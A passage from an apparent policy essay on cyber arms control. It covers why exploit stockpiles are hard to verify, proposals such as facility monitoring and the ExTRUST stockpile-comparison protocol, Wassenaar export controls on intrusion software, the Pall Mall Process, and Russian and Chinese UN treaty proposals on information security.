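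A state might try to avoid inspections by watching from outside, as the superpowers did with satellites. Borghard and Lonergan consider this dangerous for cyber weapons, because a satellite only collects images, while the cyber equivalent has to break into the other government's networks. If that government discovers the intrusion, it may be unable to tell whether the intruder is checking compliance, spying for some other purpose or preparing an attack. A government that assumes the worst could retaliate, and monitoring the agreement would then have caused the kind of crisis the agreement was supposed to prevent.

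Intelligence services break into foreign networks with or without a treaty, and most intrusions do not lead to war, so monitoring might add little to the existing risk. The larger obstacle may be that such monitoring cannot be made dependable. Applied to networks, the SALT I promise not to interfere with monitoring would mean leaving foreign intruders undisturbed. A government that kept such a promise could not protect itself from anyone who claimed to be a monitor.

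### When one exploit is enough

Adequate verification works only when small violations do not matter. If inspectors had a 10 percent chance of finding each hidden item in a year, they would probably find at least one missile in a force of twenty, but they would probably miss a single exploit. Over the five years that the NSA used EternalBlue, the inspectors' chance of finding it would have risen to 41 percent. Extra copies of the exploit would hardly improve their chances, because the copies would probably be on the same protected network.

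Other states also have less time to respond. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance of detecting a given exploit over a year, and a state needs only 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit, the chance of detecting it in those 22 days is about 0.6 percent. Even 10 percent a year is a generous estimate for something that leaves no physical trace.

These numbers matter only if one exploit can be militarily significant. A former NSA employee told the Post that if a target had discovered EternalBlue and used it against the United States, "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable". The attacker would have needed only a foothold inside the network. That is one person's judgment of an unusually powerful tool. Getting a foothold can take months, and the attacker would also have needed a payload that did lasting damage. Even then, the Pentagon might have recovered in days. Most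 exploits give access to far fewer systems. Still, a violation consisting of one exploit could be trivial or very serious, and an inspector who knew only the number could not tell which, whereas a small number of missiles was some reassurance in itself.

A state that wants a lasting capability needs more than one exploit, though, because exploits expire. In a separate study, RAND estimated that a program to maintain at least five working cyber weapons would cost about $125 million to $375 million over five years, or roughly $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. The study also found that makers of mobile phones issue minor software updates every 20 days on average, compared with every 178 days for makers of industrial control systems, the kind that run power stations. Weapons against infrastructure may therefore last longer. Even so, keeping them working takes an organization with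 programmers, test equipment and a steady budget, which is easier to notice than the exploit files themselves.

### Monitoring the organization

Nuclear monitoring had to be invented too, and satellites and sensors took years of work before governments relied on them for treaties. Verifying limits on cyber weapons may be at a similarly early stage. Reinhold and Reuter argue that cyberspace even offers an advantage, because people made it. Committees of engineers write the rules for how the internet works, so in principle they could rewrite them to make verification easier.

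Since nobody can count the software, Reinhold and Reuter propose measuring the facilities that use it. An inspector could record a site's electricity use, the heat its cooling system removes, the capacity of its network connections, the number of outside networks it connects to and the number of people who maintain the machines. These quantities are hard to disguise, and data centers already record many of them. A sudden rise might reveal a new cyber unit. Reinhold and Reuter cite the security company Mandiant, which used the growth of network capacity in one area as part of its evidence that a Chinese army hacking unit was based there.

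A more intrusive option is to log network traffic. Equipment could record the sender's and recipient's addresses, the time and the amount of data for each transmission. Each record would depend on the earlier ones, so changing one would invalidate all the later ones. Inspectors could also look inside the traffic for patterns of known exploits and for connections to services that hide a user's location.

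These proposals suit a limit on size or activity better than a limit on weapons. An intelligence agency that doubles its electricity use may be breaking into power grids, or it may be storing more intercepted telephone calls. A small team of hackers needs little electricity, and it can rent servers abroad to keep its traffic off the monitored network. Reinhold and Reuter acknowledge that monitors cannot directly detect the use of a zero-day, because nobody knows what to look for, but they suggest that stored logs may help later. After March 2017, for example, an inspector with recordings of an agency's old traffic might have searched them for EternalBlue's crafted messages. But the inspector would have needed the contents of the messages as well as the addresses, and few governments would let a rival's inspector keep the contents.

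The comparison with nuclear monitoring is only partly encouraging. Better instruments could detect more underground nuclear tests because an explosion unavoidably shakes the ground, but a stored exploit produces no signal to detect. Any solution probably has to let a state prove something about its exploits without revealing them, and cryptographers have made some progress on problems of this kind.

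### ExTRUST: comparing stockpiles in secret

*ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that would let states find out which exploits they have in common without showing them to one another. The proposal is based on the idea that a state may be willing to give up an exploit if a rival has it too, because the rival may already have protected itself against the exploit and may use it against the state's own computers. If both governments told the manufacturer about the flaw, a fix would protect everyone and neither government would lose a weapon that only it had.

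First, each state has to describe its exploits in a standard form, so that two states with the same exploit produce the same description. ExTRUST uses three items: the software product and version, the general class of weakness, and the name of the function that contains the flaw. A flaw that affects several platforms gets a separate entry for each. Each state then converts each entry into a hash, a string of characters that is easy to compute from the entry but hard to turn back into it. Identical entries produce the same hash, while even the smallest difference produces an entirely different one.

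In a first prototype, the states put their hashes on a blockchain, a shared, tamper-resistant ledger where any of them could look for matches. Reinhold and colleagues found that this would leak the secrets, because a state that cannot reverse a hash can still guess what was hashed. If a program had 50,000 functions and there were 1,000 classes of weakness (both figures invented), there would be 50 million possible entries. A state could hash them all on an ordinary computer within minutes and compare the results with its own copy of the ledger, without the other states knowing. A dishonest state could also copy a rival's hash and submit it as its own, which would produce a false match and might persuade the rival to give up an exploit that nobody else had.

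The second version replaces the ledger with multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without seeing each other's inputs. For example, three states might want to know how many exploits they have in total, though none will reveal its own number. A state with 40 exploits splits that number into three random parts that add up to 40, such as 17, −5 and 28. It keeps one part and gives one to each of the others, which do the same with their own numbers. Each state then adds up the parts it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total, and no state has seen another's number. ExTRUST uses a more elaborate method to compare hashes, designed to protect an honest state's secrets even if all the other participants cheat.

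To hide the size of its stock, every state submits the same number of entries, filling any empty places with random ones. With each entry it submits two random keys. The computation returns the first key if another state has submitted the same entry, and the second if none has. All the participants see the keys that come out, but only the state that chose a key knows which exploit it belongs to. So each state learns which of its own exploits somebody else has, and nothing about exploits it doesn't hold. It doesn't learn which other state has the exploit, unless there are only two participants.

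Reinhold and colleagues estimated how long the comparison would take by running a test computation of the same size. Five states with up to 500 exploits each would need about 31 minutes, and fifteen states with 1,000 each would need a little over eight hours. The time grows roughly with the square of the number of states. Roguski puts the number of states with offensive cyber capabilities at more than thirty. Thirty states with 500 exploits each would need about 21 hours, which is fast enough for a comparison that governments might run once a week or once a month.

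In the second version, unlike the first, a state cannot check for matches on its own. This stops the secret guessing, because every comparison needs the other states to take part. A state could still enter a few guesses among its real exploits to find out whether anyone held them, but it could not try millions.

The descriptions are a weaker point because two analysts might classify the same flaw differently, one as an error in handling numbers and the other as an error in handling memory, and the two hashes would then not match. More detailed entries would make such misses more common, while less detailed ones would let two different flaws share an entry. Reinhold and colleagues prefer missed matches to false ones, because false matches would drive states away. They leave it to future work to determine whether experts working separately would describe the same flaw the same way.

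ExTRUST also cannot verify a limit. The cryptography protects whatever a state enters, but nothing forces the state to enter every exploit it has. A government could leave out its best twenty, and the computation would still run correctly. A match does not oblige anyone to act, either. A state that learns of one could quietly protect its own computers and keep using the exploit against countries that have not been warned.

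Even so, the system could help governments decide whether to disclose a flaw by telling them whether another state has it too. In the case of EternalBlue, it would have helped only if another participating state had found the same flaw, entered it and described it in the same words. RAND's rate of 5.7 percent a year is a poor substitute for the overlap between secret stockpiles, but it implies a roughly 25 percent chance that somebody else would have found the flaw within five years. Even with the system, the NSA would probably have kept EternalBlue until the Shadow Brokers took it.

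## Controlling the tools: export rules on intrusion software

Nobody can count the exploits that an intelligence service writes and keeps, but many governments buy their hacking tools from companies, and regulators can examine the seller, the customer and the contract. Since 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, have agreed to require licenses to export some of these tools. This is the nearest thing to a working capability-based limit on cyber weapons, though it restricts only trade, not what anyone may own.

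The Arrangement dates from 1996 and has 42 member states, which keep common lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods and promise to control exports of anything on them. According to the Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control*, the regime is voluntary, has no means of enforcement and leaves each government to decide which sales to approve. (In the Cold War body that preceded it, any member could veto another's exports to the Soviet bloc.) A member may even approve a sale that another has refused, though it must tell the others within 60 days if the goods are sensitive dual-use items and the refusal came within the past three years.

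### What counts as intrusion software

The 2013 controls followed revelations in 2010 that repressive governments were using digital surveillance technology, some of it from European companies. Britain proposed a control on "offensive cyber tools", according to the free-expression network IFEX. The resulting definition of "intrusion software", which the legal website Just Security reprints, sets two conditions. First, the software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat the protective measures of a computer or other networked device. Second, it must either extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside.

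The exploit in the port city fits this definition because it got past the PDF reader's protections and made the reader run the intelligence service's commands. The program the electricity company's technicians use to control distant machines does not fit, because nobody designed it to hide or break in. The definition therefore deals with part of the dual-use problem without depending on what the owner intends.

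The list restricts exports of the systems and programs that create, deliver or control intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017), a set of Wassenaar Arrangement slides presented by the British official John King, gives two reasons for this: every piece of intrusion software is different, and any infected computer could become an export violation. A traveler whose laptop had a virus would have needed a license to take it abroad. Access Now, a digital rights group, called the controls "controversial and poorly understood", partly because the list defines intrusion software but does not control it.

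Three invented exports show how the rule works. In the first, a company in Milan sells a foreign police force a system for reading suspects' phones. The police receive a console for choosing targets, a server that delivers an exploit to the phone, and a hidden program that copies the phone's messages. The company needs a license because the list covers the console and the server, which exist to deliver and control the hidden program, though not the program itself, which is intrusion software. The slides give a law enforcement toolkit of this kind as an example of a controlled item. The rule suits such a product because the customer can do little without the console. It may not cover a broker who sells only an exploit file, although notes explaining how to develop the exploit could count as technology.

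In the second case, a company exports a penetration-testing program, which creates exploits and sends them to a client's computers. The client has agreed to this, but the definition does not mention consent. The slides list such software as controlled, but they list open-source penetration-testing software as not controlled, because the Arrangement exempts anything available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A government can therefore download a free tool that a company might need permission to sell to it. The same exemption seems to cover the NSA's tools after the Shadow Brokers published them.

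The third export is a bug report. A researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a Japanese company's router and e-mails the company an explanation of how to get past the router's defenses and run code on it. Anyone could use the explanation to write an exploit, so on a literal reading it is technology for developing intrusion software. According to the slides, reports sent to bug bounty programs, in which companies pay for news of flaws, are not controlled. But the 2013 definition contained no such exception, and the researcher could not be sure that American officials would read it the same way.

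### The American draft and the exemptions

In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, proposed a rule to put the 2013 controls into American law. Security researchers and technology companies protested because they feared they would need a license to tell a foreign manufacturer about a flaw or to discuss an attack with colleagues in another country. A known flaw can become a working exploit within weeks, as RAND found, so a researcher who waited a month for a license might warn the manufacturer too late. The United States did not adopt the proposed rule and went back to the other Wassenaar members to change the text of the controls.

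The members first narrowed the list of controlled tools. The 2013 text covered software for the "operation" of intrusion software or for "communication with" it, which could have included a program that defenders use to contact malware and study its replies. The slides show later wording that covers "command and control" instead. Then, in December 2017, the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, provided it goes to those responsible for fixing the problem. The researcher in Boston could now explain the flaw to the router's maker without a license, but the exemption would not apply if she sold the same explanation to an exploit broker abroad.

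The United States issued its rule in October 2021, almost eight years after Wassenaar adopted the controls, and it took effect the following March. The rule requires a license in principle, but a broad exception lets companies export to most countries without applying for one. The exception is much narrower for government customers in countries such as China and Russia. It also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the tool on computers without their owners' permission.

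The 2013 definition relied on technical features, much as Reinhold and Reuter recommend for cyber weapons generally. Penetration testers and spies use tools with the same features, so the later exemptions depend on who receives the item and what they will do with it. An export official can ask about both before the sale, but an arms inspector examining a government's own exploits would have no customer to ask about.

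### What export controls miss

Export rules don't apply when a state writes its own exploits and keeps them at home. The NSA, for example, could have developed and held EternalBlue without a license. The controls mainly affect governments that have to buy their tools. This is a large group, as British intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have bought commercial hacking tools, but the controls don't cover much of what the strongest cyber powers can do.

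Coverage also varies among exporting countries. China and Israel are not members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, though Israel's law adopts its lists automatically. In the European Union, the controls are directly applicable law, according to SIPRI (2026). South Africa is a member, but its law still referred to the 2010 lists when New America's *A Guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* described it, so it did not cover the items added in 2013. A company could face stricter rules in a non-member country than in a member country. Updating the lists has also become harder, because every change needs consensus and Russia, a member, has blocked new items since 2022.

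No international inspector checks compliance. Each government supervises its own exporters, and members exchange reports on some of the licenses they grant and refuse. In 2023, EU governments issued 330 licenses for cyber-surveillance items and refused 20, according to the European Commission. That category is broader than tools for intrusion software. The figures leave out anything companies sold without applying for a license. Companies can send software abroad as a download, but they have to ship AI chips physically.

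Companies can also sell through intermediaries. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) summarizes an Atlantic Council report on a market of more than 500 entities in over 40 countries. The Israeli spyware maker Quadream sold abroad through a reseller, InReach Technologies, which the report says was founded solely to promote Quadream's product outside Israel and avoid EU export controls. In 2021 Bangladesh bought from a reseller for Intellexa, the maker of the Predator spyware, through a Swiss broker operating from the British Virgin Islands. Researchers later reconstructed these deals, so the market is not completely secret, but the licensing system had not prevented them.

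### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France have tried to supplement the export rules with political pressure. In February 2024 they launched the Pall Mall Process at a London meeting of governments, companies, academics and campaigners. It deals with "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", which include spyware, vulnerabilities for sale and hackers for hire. The opening declaration, in the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), called for international action on the spread and irresponsible use of these tools and services, but accepted that states have legitimate reasons to develop and use them.

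A second conference, in Paris in April 2025, produced a voluntary code of practice for states. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), published by the UK government, recommends that governments license a tool only for a specific end user and a defined lawful purpose, and consider whether the buyer might use it for internal repression. Under the code, governments should also exclude irresponsible companies from government contracts and try to stop officials with hacking skills from misusing those skills after leaving public service. They should record their decisions to use commercial tools and have an independent body review that use. The code covers more than Wassenaar, which addresses only exports.

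The code's first 25 supporters included the United States, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, as well as Greece, Hungary and Poland, where there had been serious spyware abuses. Two more countries have joined since. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, reports that Israel and India, which both have companies that sell such tools, stayed out, as did Spain. The process also excludes tools that governments develop themselves, so the code restricts an agency with its own programmers no more than the export rules do.

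In November 2026 a third conference produced guidelines under which companies should vet customers, build in safeguards against misuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. The guidelines carry no penalties, Martin (2026) reports in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*. Representatives of 43 countries attended, but only 14 governments endorsed the text. The list in Dnews' *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware* includes the United States, Britain, France, the Bahamas and Costa Rica, but only 12 of the 25 states that first backed the 2025 code. Greece is among those missing. Martin found no clear reason why so many governments did not endorse the guidelines.

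Supporters of the code said they would regularly review progress but have not agreed how. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center said after the conference that "there isn't really a feedback or reporting mechanism", as quoted by Starks (2026) in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*. Alexandra Paulus, a security researcher in Berlin, told Panagiotopoulos that without an accountability mechanism the code is a "mere declaration of intent". She also doubts that governments would accept one, since many consider these tools important to their security.

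*International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026*, an assessment by an industry coalition called the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, found little evidence that any signatory had changed its behavior. It also reported that spyware companies or their infrastructure were still present in seven signatory states. Their presence is weak evidence of a breach, because the code allows the trade to continue. The code's wording is so permissive that it would be hard to prove that any government had broken it. For example, several commitments require a state only to be "exploring opportunities" to do something.

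Better evidence comes from the victims' devices. In October 2026 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, exposed an Israeli advertising company whose ads could infect a phone as soon as they appeared. According to ITPro's *Israeli digital ad agency caught serving first in-the-wild zero-click spyware*, customers had used the spyware against dozens of devices belonging to Al Jazeera journalists. Google and an advertising trade body then removed the company from their lists of approved vendors. The researchers could uncover the operation because it reached millions of users and left traces on infected phones.

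### Regulating use instead of tools

Experience of this kind has persuaded many specialists to give up on limiting tools. For *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (2023), Helene Pleil, Thomas Reinhold and Christian Reuter reviewed the literature and interviewed experts on the obstacles to cyber arms control. They found problems with definitions, dual use, verification, the speed of technical change and the role of private companies, and a lack of political will. In Computer Weekly's account of the study, *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach?*, Pleil concluded that "the focus must be on banning certain actions". The experts they interviewed saw no chance of verifying limits on the tools themselves, because inspections would be too intrusive.

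Interviews are a good way to learn which obstacles specialists consider serious, but they do not test whether a ban on actions would work any better. The experts probably knew much of the literature under review, so their agreement with it is not fully independent support. In other work, Reinhold and Reuter are more hopeful and propose measuring the facilities that hackers use. A lack of political will would weaken a ban on actions as much as it would weaken a limit on tools.

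The history of the export controls gives Pleil's conclusion some support. Governments began with a technical definition and had to add exemptions based on recipients and purposes before researchers could work with it. But evidence that somebody has broken a rule on use usually comes after the harm, as it would in the port city. With licensing, an official can act earlier by refusing a sale to a police force known for spying on journalists. A state that writes its own exploits needs no licence, so other governments may have to wait for an attack and then establish who ordered it.

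## The Russian and Chinese proposals for an information security treaty

A treaty among governments could cover the hacking tools that export rules miss. Russia has been raising the subject at the United Nations since 1998. Russia and China use the term "information security", which is broader than "cybersecurity" because it covers what people read online as well as the computers they use. Western governments have resisted that broader scope from the beginning.

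### From the 1998 resolution to the 2023 concept

According to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*, the first text was a draft resolution that Russia introduced in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. (ICT, or information and communications technologies, is the UN's term for computers and networks.) The resolution invited governments to give their views on basic definitions and on whether to develop international principles, and did not prohibit anything.

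Russia then tried to turn expert discussions into treaty talks. According to *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026), Russia wanted a group of government experts, which first met in 2004, to prepare the way for a treaty, but the group worked by consensus and deadlocked. In a second group, which began in 2009, the United States tried to prevent a treaty by joining Russia in proposing voluntary norms. Groups in 2013 and 2015 expanded the norms and agreed in principle that international law applies in cyberspace. Painter was the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues from 2011 to 2017, so this is an insider's account by an opponent of the treaty.

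In 2011 Russia published a draft convention that defined an information weapon as technology and methods for waging information war. Its definition of information war included psychological campaigns to destabilize another state's society, so a broadcast could count as an information weapon, just as a virus could. The same year, Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan submitted a voluntary code of conduct to the UN General Assembly. States that accepted it would have pledged not to spread information weapons, and to help curb information that undermined other countries' stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment". In 2015 six members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security group that includes Russia and China, submitted a new version, also voluntary, that dropped that phrase and any mention of information weapons.

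Russia returned to proposing a binding text in March 2023, when it presented a concept for a UN convention. In May, Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria sent an updated concept to the Secretary-General (*Letter dated 15 May 2023*, A/77/894). Russia circulated another update in December 2024.

China did not sign that letter. It has put its name to the voluntary codes but left Russia to propose the binding text. Its diplomats have called the Russian concept a "good foundation" for new law, Pavlova and colleagues report, but they also sidelined proposals to hold states more accountable for malicious cyber activity. At China's demand, a UN working group deleted from its final report a paragraph suggesting that states are responsible for proxies operating from their territory. The Russian concept has a similar provision, under which states would avoid using intermediaries and try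 to keep private hackers from attacking other countries from their soil. China may find it easier to accept a duty to try to prevent such attacks than responsibility for proxies, or it may doubt that anyone will ever conclude the treaty.

### What the 2023 concept would prohibit

The *Updated Concept of the Convention of the United Nations on Ensuring International Information Security* (2023), nine pages long in an unofficial English translation, outlines what a convention "could include". It has no section of definitions and never uses the phrase "information weapon". Russia thereby avoided having to define a weapon, but the prohibitions depend on other undefined terms, such as "computer attacks" and interference in "internal affairs".

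Most of the prohibitions limit behavior. States would not threaten or use force against another state's information infrastructure. They would not use ICT to undermine another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or independence, or to interfere in its internal affairs. They would not support activities that intentionally damage critical infrastructure, a commitment already included in a voluntary UN norm of 2015, and they would not interfere with the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents. They would also abstain from "hostile propaganda" meant to interfere in other states' affairs, and from doctrines and plans aimed at escalating conflict.

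The concept would not limit the exploits a state holds. Its introduction includes a complaint that states are developing ICT capabilities for military purposes, but no provision would stop them. The two closest provisions would bar states from planting hidden functions in technology products and manufacturers from withholding information on vulnerabilities in what they sell. Neither would have affected EternalBlue, because the NSA found the flaw in Windows rather than planting it, and Microsoft could not disclose a flaw it did not know about.

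The *Updated Concept* also lists eleven threats that the convention should address. For seven of them it cites UN documents, many of them reports that Western governments had accepted. The other four have no citation:

- using another state's information resources without its permission
- publishing tools for computer attacks, or instructions for them, where anyone can get them
- spreading information that harms a society's "spiritual, moral and cultural environment"
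- the difficulty of identifying the source of an attack quickly and accurately

A version of the phrase the sponsors dropped in 2015 had therefore returned. The item on attack tools would cover the free penetration-testing software that the Wassenaar members deliberately left uncontrolled, though the concept has no prohibition corresponding to that item.

### What it requires of accusers and inspectors

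The concept puts most of the obligations concerning attribution on the accuser. It lists "unsubstantiated accusations" among the threats and would make them inadmissible, particularly when a government uses them to justify sanctions. A government could not blame a state solely because an attack came from that state's territory or networks. It would have to substantiate the charge and consider all relevant information, including the wider context. States would also have to cooperate in tracing attacks launched from their territory.

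Much of this is uncontroversial as voluntary guidance, and the 2015 expert report already included the call to substantiate accusations. The convention would make the guidance law, but the concept does not specify how much proof is enough or who would judge it, and it does not propose a neutral body to attribute attacks. Suppose the port city's government traced the blackout to the rented server and, with help from its spies, to three operators in the neighboring state. The server alone would not be enough evidence under the treaty. To satisfy the rule, the government might have to reveal how its spies knew, and the neighbor could still call the accusation unsubstantiated.

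The *Updated Concept* deals with verification in a few lines. It says the convention should include "mechanisms to verify the implementation of its provisions", under UN auspices and with respect for the sovereign equality of states. It gives permanent bodies of all the parties and regular review conferences as examples, and leaves the details to negotiation. Delegates at a review conference can debate evidence, but someone else has to collect it. The nearest thing to monitoring is a proposal that states exchange technical information about attacks on them, perhaps in a standard format. That would help show how the attacks affected the victims, but would help less in identifying who was responsible.

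Russia had promoted the subject for 25 years by then, but it devoted far more of the outline to wrongful accusations than to detecting violations. An outline need not contain a full inspection system, since negotiators usually work that out later.

### The objections and the replies

Critics mainly fear that the treaty would restrict speech. The 2011 definition of an information weapon made that easy to argue. The 2023 concept drops the term, so the objection now rests on the passages about harmful information and hostile propaganda. Russia can answer that the concept also protects free expression and cites the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which itself allows limits for national security, public order, health and morals. But the Covenant requires such limits to be necessary as well as lawful, while the concept requires only that they accord with legislation, which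 a government can write to suit itself.

A related but separate complaint concerns state control of information. The concept would recognize each state's right to "manage its information and cultural space" under its own laws. It also presents the lack of institutions to ensure "de-anonymization", or identifying the people behind online activity, as a problem. *The Dangers of a New Russian Proposal for a UN Convention*, Valentin Weber's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, interprets this as an attempt to legitimize domestic surveillance. De-anonymization is also the only idea in the concept that might make attribution much easier. However, a system that identified every user would expose dissidents as well as criminals, and it might still miss an intelligence service that used stolen identities.

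Many states, including Sweden, South Korea, Colombia, Austria and the United States, say existing law is enough, according to CFR. It also notes that every country accepts that the UN Charter applies to cyberspace. Pavlova and colleagues warn that a new treaty could cast doubt on whether older ones, such as the Geneva Conventions, apply there too. Irina Tyazhlova, the Russian delegate who presented the treaty concept, disagreed that existing law is enough. In *Statement by Representative of the Russian Federation Ms. Irina Tyazhlova*, she said voluntary rules "are not enough" while threats grow and states build offensive capabilities.

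Tyazhlova was right that the UN's cyber norms are not binding. The UN Charter, which is binding, forbids the use of force. That ban might cover the blackout in the port city, but probably not the months the operators spent exploring the company's network. The Russian concept would not clearly fill that gap. It calls the unauthorized use of another state's information resources a threat, but does not state whether breaking in only to read files violates sovereignty.

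Each side also accuses the other of seeking an advantage. Tyazhlova said that the treaty's opponents wanted to "keep their hands free". Pavlova and colleagues suspect that Russia wants a ban on certain cyber weapons so that it can catch up by violating the ban while the West complies. They also concede that the major powers with offensive capabilities have little interest in limiting their freedom of action. That supports Tyazhlova's charge, but it applies equally to Russia and China.

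In *Resistance Is Not Futile*, a paper for the US Air War College, Rogers (2010) discusses at length whether a treaty could be verified. She expects states to present their attack tools as espionage tools, which no treaty regulates, or to reveal a few obsolete ones as a token gesture. Inspections might even start an arms race, because each state could copy the ideas it saw. Rogers was writing about limits on weapons, so most of this does not apply to the 2023 concept. But it would still be a problem that, without reliable attribution, monitors could not tell a state's hackers from private ones, and so could not tell which party, if any, had broken the treaty.

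Finally, critics point to the sponsors' own conduct. Weber calls Russia's appeal for noninterference "pure hypocrisy" given its cyber operations against Ukraine, and Pavlova and colleagues argue that binding rules mean little to governments that routinely break existing ones. Russia dismisses such accusations as political. Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* reports that in July 2026 the Russian delegate Alexander Radovitsky called the latest European accusations false and fabricated and said the accusers had offered no proof. He also accused NATO countries of practicing attacks on Russian infrastructure in their exercises and of supporting Ukrainian hackers.

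A rule can be good even if its sponsor has a bad record. The United States signed the INF Treaty while accusing the Soviet Union of breaking other treaties, but it insisted on inspectors. Distrust of Russia would give other governments reason to want more verification than the concept offers. Tyazhlova argued that states could be held accountable for compliance only after a binding treaty existed. Weber prefers a rival French and Egyptian plan, the program of action, partly because it could start at once. That plan is voluntary and relies on surveys that governments fill in about themselves, so it would not verify much either.

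### Verification or purpose

The deadlock seems to come more from disagreement over the treaty's purpose than from verification. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a test ban and argued over the number of inspections. The debate over information security has not reached that stage. Pavlova and colleagues list half a dozen objections that states raised to the treaty, but do not name verification among them.

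Verification played a larger part in the objections than the list suggests, because two of them depend on it. One is that Russia and China would not comply, which would matter less if others could catch them. The other is that dual-use technology is "not amenable to classification and restriction as weapons", and a monitor cannot check a limit on items it cannot classify.

Perfect verification would not make Western governments accept the proposed rules on information. If an instrument could detect every violation and identify the culprit, states would worry less about Russian cheating, and Russia would find it harder to call accusations fabricated. But Western governments would consider a perfectly enforced ban on hostile propaganda worse than one that nobody could enforce. If Russia instead dropped everything about content and control of information and proposed only a ban on destructive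 attacks, the ban would resemble norms that states have already accepted. The main remaining questions would be whether anyone could prove a violation and whether the strongest cyber powers wanted to be bound at all.

Russia's campaign for a treaty on cybercrime partly tests this reasoning. The Russian draft covered almost any offense involving technology, including incitement to "extremist" activities. Negotiators removed those provisions, and the convention that the General Assembly adopted in 2024 covers a much narrower set of traditional crimes. Such a treaty mainly requires governments to pass laws and share evidence, which other governments can observe without searching for secret software. States could therefore agree when the text left out the disputed content and there was little hidden conduct to verify. The evidence is limited, because Pavlova and colleagues attribute the final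 compromise more to fatigue than to genuine agreement.

### The Global Mechanism

States now continue the argument in a permanent body. Russia launched an open-ended working group in 2019 to rival the smaller expert groups, and for years the two camps put forward competing resolutions. In 2020 the First Committee approved one from each side at the same meeting, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves 15 Draft Resolutions, Decisions on Disarmament Measures*. In October 2022 a Russian-led resolution on future talks received 112 votes, and the French and Egyptian program of action received 157. With 193 member states, at least 76 must have voted for both. The votes therefore cannot show whether most countries want a treaty, as Tyazhlova claimed, or oppose one, as Pavlova and colleagues maintain. A year later Russia voted against the program of action. Its delegate described the program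 as a Western attempt to undermine the working group, according to the UN summary of the meeting.

States compromised in 2025 by creating the UN Global Mechanism, a standing forum on cyber threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for less equipped countries. The disputes resumed at its organizational session in March 2026. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, proposed to appoint the leaders of the forum's two working groups, while Russia, Iran, China and Belarus wanted all members to choose them by consensus, according to CADE's *UN ICT security forum discusses procedures amid disagreement over facilitator roles*. A consensus rule would have let any one state block a candidate. López made the appointments herself, choosing diplomats from Australia and Egypt for the group on threats to critical infrastructure, and from Malaysia and the Netherlands for the group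 on building countries' defensive skills, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

Outside organizations had less success. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that 50 of the 92 that applied to take part were blocked. Russia alone objected to 43. A single state can exclude an applicant without giving a reason. Hakmeh and Kaspar both work for organizations that were blocked. Russia defended its objections in Kommersant, saying that participants should be objective and that some applicants had made politicized assessments. European countries also blocked some Russian organizations.

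The blocked applicants include security companies, universities and campaign groups. Hakmeh and Kaspar point out that companies often detect attacks before governments know how serious they are. Verifying any rule on hacking would require such evidence. The blocked applicants can still submit written comments, and experts can speak in the working groups, but the applicants cannot join the sessions where states negotiate the text.

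The UN Global Mechanism held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements and for improvements to a directory of officials whom governments can contact after an incident, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Most Western states, led by the United States, wanted any new norms to be voluntary. Russia's list of threats included technology companies that work for armies and intelligence services, hidden functions in products, and satellite internet services that it accused of helping to incite protests. China complained that a state it did not name was seeking absolute superiority in cyberspace and building AI into its offensive operations. It also objected to Western countries discussing in a small group what the most advanced AI models can do in cyberattacks and defense, and wanted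 all interested states to take part.

The session also included an example of the dispute over attribution. A few days earlier, the EU and Britain had imposed sanctions on nine people and four organizations from Russia over alleged cyberattacks, and EU members repeated the accusations at the session. These were the accusations that Radovitsky called fabricated. The 2023 concept would bar sanctions based on unsubstantiated accusations, and Russia would presumably have invoked that rule. The American delegate promised to name the countries responsible for cyber threats and named Iran first.

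In October the dispute moved to the First Committee, where Russia introduced a draft resolution favoring a binding treaty based on national sovereignty. France replied that Russia's actions were incompatible with the principles it advocated there. Ukraine accused Russia of trying to control the Mechanism from outside because it had failed to do so from within. Australia supported the criticism and Iran took a milder position, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. The Russian delegation called the accusations baseless and said its wording was neutral and faithful to earlier UN work.

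Russia can still win votes at the UN. In November the General Assembly's Second Committee approved a separate Russian draft, on the governance of non-military AI, by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*. A simple majority in the Assembly would be enough to open negotiations on an information security treaty, as it was for the cybercrime convention. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and by May 2026 only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified the cybercrime convention.

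## Attribution as a way to verify conduct: the NotPetya attack

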